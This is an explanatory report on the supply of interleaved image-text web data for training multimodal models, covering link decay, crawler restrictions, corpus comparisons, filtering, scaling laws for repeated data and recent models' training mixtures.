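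Image links may fail even faster. OBELICS obtained images from 55% of its links, although the snapshots were only about a year and a half old on average. A 16% annual loss would have left 77% working. Some downloads may have failed for other reasons, but a new attempt would probably recover fewer images from the 2018 snapshots than MINT-1T did.

Website owners can also bar AI crawlers. The estimate of 5.5 trillion tokens doesn't exclude text on sites that do, and the share of usable text on those sites in 2025 and 2026 is unknown. About 5 trillion tokens would remain if those sites held a tenth of the text, and about 3.7 trillion if they held a third. New restrictions don't remove text from older snapshots, but a site can still refuse to supply the images.

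The type of material lost may matter as much as the amount. In August 2024, Epoch AI expected copyright restrictions to have little effect on the total volume of training data but possibly a larger effect on books and reputable news. News articles are a natural source of interleaved documents because they often combine long text with photographs. Some publishers, including *The Atlantic* and *TIME*, have made agreements with OpenAI, but such agreements can give one company access without making the material available for open corpora.

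### Video as a further source

Video could add many more images, but it has so far added little text. *OmniCorpus* includes 10 million documents made from four existing video datasets, averaging 210 images and 770 text tokens each. These documents supply about a quarter of the corpus's images but less than 0.5% of its text.

YouTube has far more video than this. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 5% to 50% of uploaded hours contain speech. If the same share of its 14 billion videos could each supply 770 tokens, they would add 0.5 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens. The upper figure is close to the estimate for the whole indexed web, but it holds only if ordinary videos are as suitable as those researchers selected for their datasets and builders could get permission to use them.

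## Whether a larger corpus makes a better model

Researchers have tested which kinds of documents help a multimodal model far more often than they have tested how many documents it needs. To measure the effect of size alone, they would have to train models on larger and larger samples of the same mixture, for long enough that the smaller samples ran out of new material. The main comparisons of interleaved corpora, all from 2023 and 2024, instead gave each model about the same amount of training. Work from 2026 comes closer to measuring the effect of size, but it mostly uses captioned images or images alone.

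### Interleaved documents or image-text pairs

The OBELICS paper compares 9-billion-parameter models trained on image-text pairs from LAION, on OBELICS, or on both, using few-shot evaluations with four worked examples. The model trained on OBELICS matched the one trained on pairs after seeing about a tenth as many images, and its average score was higher. The model trained on pairs did slightly better at captioning, classification and reading text in images, but it gradually got worse at answering questions about images during training. Training on both datasets worked better than training on either alone.

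The tenfold reduction applies only to the number of images. Both models received sequences with the same number of tokens, but an interleaved sequence has fewer images and more text, so the reduction in tokens must be smaller.

McKinzie and colleagues varied the proportions more finely for MM1, testing five ratios of captions to interleaved documents with a language model of 1.2 billion parameters. As the share of captions rose, the average score without worked examples increased from 25.8% to 39.3%, but few-shot scores fell. When interleaved documents made up at least half of the data, the model scored over 58% with four examples and over 61% with eight. With too few interleaved documents, these scores dropped to 43.7% and 45%. Three of the eight benchmarks test captioning, which favours training on captions.

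A small amount of better data also improved MM1. Model-written captions made up only 7% of its caption data, but including them raised few-shot scores by 2.4 and 4 percentage points.

These experiments support including interleaved documents in the mixture, at least for few-shot use. It is less clear how much of the benefit remains after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on sample questions and answers. In *OmniCorpus*, a model fine-tuned without first training on interleaved data scored 73.1 with four examples, while one first trained on a million interleaved documents scored 73.9. Adding few-shot samples to the fine-tuning data made a much larger difference, raising the second model's score to 77.9. McKinzie and colleagues, however, found that the trends in their tests persisted after fine-tuning.

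### Equal budgets, different corpora

The creators of MINT-1T trained three models with 4.6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, counting text and visual tokens together. Half of the training batches contained captioned images, and the other half contained interleaved documents from one of three sources. The results in *MINT-1T* were:

| Source of interleaved documents | Four-shot average | Eight-shot average | MMMU | Mantis-Eval |
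|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELICS | 61.2 | 63.3 | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| MINT-1T, web pages only | 60.9 | 63.0 | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| MINT-1T, all sources | 62.3 | 64.6 | 41.3 | 43.3 |

MMMU tests knowledge of academic subjects with questions that include images, and Mantis-Eval tests reasoning across several images.

A model trained on MINT-1T's web pages performed slightly worse than one trained on OBELICS on all four measures. Adding PDFs and arXiv papers to the training data put the MINT-1T model ahead on three of them, with a clear gain on the science and technology questions in MMMU. PDFs made up 45% of the interleaved documents in this mixture, but only about 2% of the documents in MINT-1T. The mixture was chosen deliberately, and a random sample of the corpus might not produce the same improvement.

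The small gap between the two sets of web pages also depends on the model. When the MINT-1T team repeated the test with a different model design, based on Idefics2, the model trained on MINT-1T's web pages scored 65.0 with four examples and the one trained on OBELICS scored 64.3.

Because the training budgets were equal, this comparison is a fair test of the mix of sources but does not test the tenfold difference in size. OBELICS has about 160 billion tokens at the 128 visual tokens per image used in these experiments. Even if all 10 billion training tokens had come from interleaved documents, the model trained on OBELICS would have seen only 6% of it. The model trained on all of MINT-1T's sources saw less than 1% of that corpus. Neither model ran short of new documents, so the unused remainder could not affect the scores. The MINT-1T paper leaves training on larger subsets to future work.

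*OmniCorpus* compares models trained on a million documents from each corpus, so it does not test whether a larger corpus makes a better model. It averages each model's scores on two question-answering and two captioning benchmarks. With four examples in the prompt, the model trained on MMC4 scored 47.3, the one trained on OBELICS 58.2 and the one trained on OmniCorpus's Common Crawl documents 58.7. Without examples, the OBELICS model scored 31.3, the MMC4 model 29.6 and the OmniCorpus model 28.3.

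MMC4's low few-shot score may partly reflect the type of model used in the comparison. OmniCorpus reports that this type worked better with images in their original positions, while a model built like Flamingo worked better with images placed by similarity to the text, as in MMC4.

Two further tests concern variety in the training data. In the first, a model trained on a million documents made from videos, with six frames in each, had the best question-answering scores in the comparison but the lowest captioning scores. In the second, training on a million documents from Chinese websites raised the score on MMBench-CN, a Chinese benchmark, from 59.8 to 62.5.

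### Smaller pools of better documents

The OmniCorpus team also tested how strictly to filter a corpus. They made successively smaller pools from the 988 million Common Crawl documents, using scores for qualities such as fluency and advertising content. For each pool, they trained a model on one million randomly drawn documents.

| Documents in the pool | Average without examples | Four-shot average |
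|---|---|---|
| 988M | 28.2 | 54.5 |
| 600M | 28.9 | 55.1 |
| 200M | 28.3 | 58.7 |
| 40M | 24.6 | 57.6 |
| 8M | 25.5 | 56.0 |
| 2.5M | 28.4 | 58.2 |

In *OmniCorpus*, filtering from 988 million documents to 200 million raised the four-shot average by 4.2 points. Half of this gain came from OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge. Filtering further did not help. *OmniCorpus* suggests that very strict filtering leaves documents that are too alike, but the smallest pool did almost as well as the best one. The table gives no error ranges, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

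On every benchmark, the results for the 200-million-document pool are identical to those reported for OmniCorpus in the comparison with MMC4 and OBELICS. The score of 58.7 therefore comes from a filtered fifth of the Common Crawl documents. The full pool scored 54.5, lower than OBELICS.

This is good evidence that quality matters when the amount of training is fixed. It doesn't show that a developer could do without the larger pool, because every model saw only a million documents. A developer who wanted to train on 100 million different documents, but had a pool of only 2.5 million, would have to loosen the filtering or repeat documents.

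### More tokens or more knowledge

A newer model can use less multimodal training data than its predecessor, as Alibaba's Qwen series shows. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports 600 billion text and visual tokens for the first phase of pretraining and 800 billion for the second, or 1.4 trillion in total. *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists 4.1 trillion for the next model, Qwen2.5-VL, and about 2.2 trillion for its successor, Qwen3-VL. Qwen's developers described Qwen3-VL as the most capable vision-language model in the series when they released it in 2025 (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

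The fall from 4.1 trillion to 2.2 trillion is weak evidence against the value of data, because the text models behind the series also changed. Zou and colleagues list 7 trillion training tokens for the text model Qwen2, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. A stronger text model may need less multimodal training to reach the same level. The multimodal totals also combine several kinds of data, so they don't show whether the interleaved part grew or shrank.

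Zou and colleagues argue that progress depends more on knowledge density, by which they mean the amount and diversity of information in the training data. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on the same images, for about 100 billion tokens each. For the first, 17% of the data was questions and answers about images. For the second, they replaced these with captions that another model wrote for the same images. For the third, they generated new questions and answers from those captions.

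The average scores on nine benchmarks were 60.2, 59.7 and 60.5. Zou and colleagues concluded that the original questions added little information beyond what a good caption contains. But removing the questions lowered the score on at least one benchmark, MMBench (a general test of image understanding), from 75.1 to 70.0. They also reported that adding more knowledge to captions consistently improved results.

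The three-model experiment is better evidence about the effect of format than about the effect of volume. Every model had the same token budget, so the experiment didn't test the effect of more tokens. The captions may also include knowledge from the model that wrote them.

The argument could favor either interleaved documents or captions, which Zou and colleagues did not compare. Web pages have more text per image than captions do, but McKinzie and colleagues note that this text is, on average, less relevant to the image.

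### New data or repeated data

Scaling laws offer a more direct way to study quantity. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data it has not seen. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted one to 268 experiments with text, images and audio. Their models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The formula starts from the standard form:

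loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens of a given kind. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For images, β is 0.51, so ten times as much new data would reduce the last term by about 69%. For text, β is 0.34, so the reduction would be about 54%. In these experiments, more data clearly helped, but with diminishing returns.

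Repeated data helped much less. Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the token count with the number of unique tokens multiplied by a factor for repetition:

factor = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) / R))

Here r is the number of passes over the data, and R sets how quickly repetition loses value. For images, R was 1.00, so all the repeated passes together can never be worth more than one pass over new data. The second pass is worth 63% of a pass over new data, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. In the experiments, five passes over 5 billion image tokens did no better than one pass over about 15 billion.

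Repeated data loses value, which makes unique data more valuable. If text lost value at the rate fitted for images, five passes over the estimated 5.5 trillion tokens of remaining interleaved text would be worth about 11 trillion new tokens instead of 28 trillion. The true figure may be higher, because earlier research found that text loses little value over the first four passes.

None of these experiments tested interleaved web documents directly. Their image data consisted of image-caption pairs, some with the caption first and some with the image first. The closest evidence is on how text and images affect each other when a model trains on both. Overall, they interfered with each other. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images would cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. But when Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding separately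 from image generation, adding text improved understanding. This is encouraging for interleaved documents, although the text came from separate sources.

The paper also applies its formula to a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters and access to 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens. The recommended mix uses only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens but makes 2.6 passes over the images, so new images would be more useful to such a model than new text. However, the example is far outside the range of the experiments, and the formula's constants depend on the tokenizers, model design and data quality, according to the paper.

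A 2026 study by Raphael Kreft varied the number of images more directly. It added a stage of training on images without text before the training on image-caption pairs. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Increasing this first stage from zero to about 57 billion visual tokens raised accuracy on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 67% to 71%. Accuracy on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, rose from 50% to 54%. At larger budgets, the gains flattened, and scores on text benchmarks and on image questions that require knowledge began to fall.

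### What recent open models train on

Apertus 1.5, released by a group of Swiss research institutions in October 2026, is a recent example of an open model that uses a large interleaved corpus. Its developers further trained their existing text models on text, images and audio. For the 8-billion-parameter version, about 1.3 trillion of the 4 trillion tokens in the three main training stages came from image data, including captions.

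For the first stage of Apertus 1.5, the interleaved corpus MINT-1T supplied about 336 billion of the 371 billion tokens of image data, or roughly 90%. But the developers used the images in this stage without their accompanying text, as in Kreft's study.

The 336 billion tokens are visual tokens, at roughly 1,800 per image, so they should not be read as a third of MINT-1T's one trillion text tokens. The data contains 188 million samples from MINT-1T. If each is a single image, the developers used between 5% and 6% of the images in the corpus. Refusals by website owners explain little of the reduction, since Xu and colleagues removed only about 2% of MINT-1T for that reason. A stricter rule that kept only sites listed in a database of crawling permissions would have removed about 96%.

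In the second stage, image-text pairs became the main type of image data. The largest source was Recap-DataComp-1B, a set of web images with captions rewritten by a model, which supplied 243 billion tokens. Another 153 billion came from the caption data of LLaVA-OneVision 1.5, an open model. Together, the two sources account for nearly half of the image data in this stage. Xu and colleagues kept informative captions from some sources and generated new ones where the originals were missing, repetitive or uninformative. They caution that the generated captions can contain factual errors.

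The training data still included some interleaved material. PIN-200M, a collection of paired and interleaved documents, supplied 38 billion tokens in the second stage. The arXiv part of MINT-1T supplied about 17 billion tokens in the third stage, which also included charts, formulas and museum images. Together, these two sources made up about 4% of the image data across the three stages.

Other developers have kept interleaved documents in their training data while changing the rest of the mixture. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes using interleaved documents in the second and third stages of training. The third stage has the largest token budget and the highest-quality data, with a smaller share of captions and more material for understanding and reasoning.

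For image generation, some developers now make interleaved data themselves. In *Images in Sentences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) considered web corpora too noisy because their text and images often match only loosely, so they built 15 million samples, 10 million from still images and 5 million from videos. For a still image, one model describes the scene, and others cut out and describe the objects in it. A language model then writes an instruction with each cut-out placed beside the words that refer to it.

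Zhang and colleagues used these samples to train INSET, which they built on an existing image generator called BAGEL. On their own benchmark, INSET scored 0.93 for preserving the objects in the input images, compared with 0.61 for BAGEL, and 0.75 for following the text, compared with 0.45. INSET also takes its instructions in a different format, so the new data may account for only part of the improvement.
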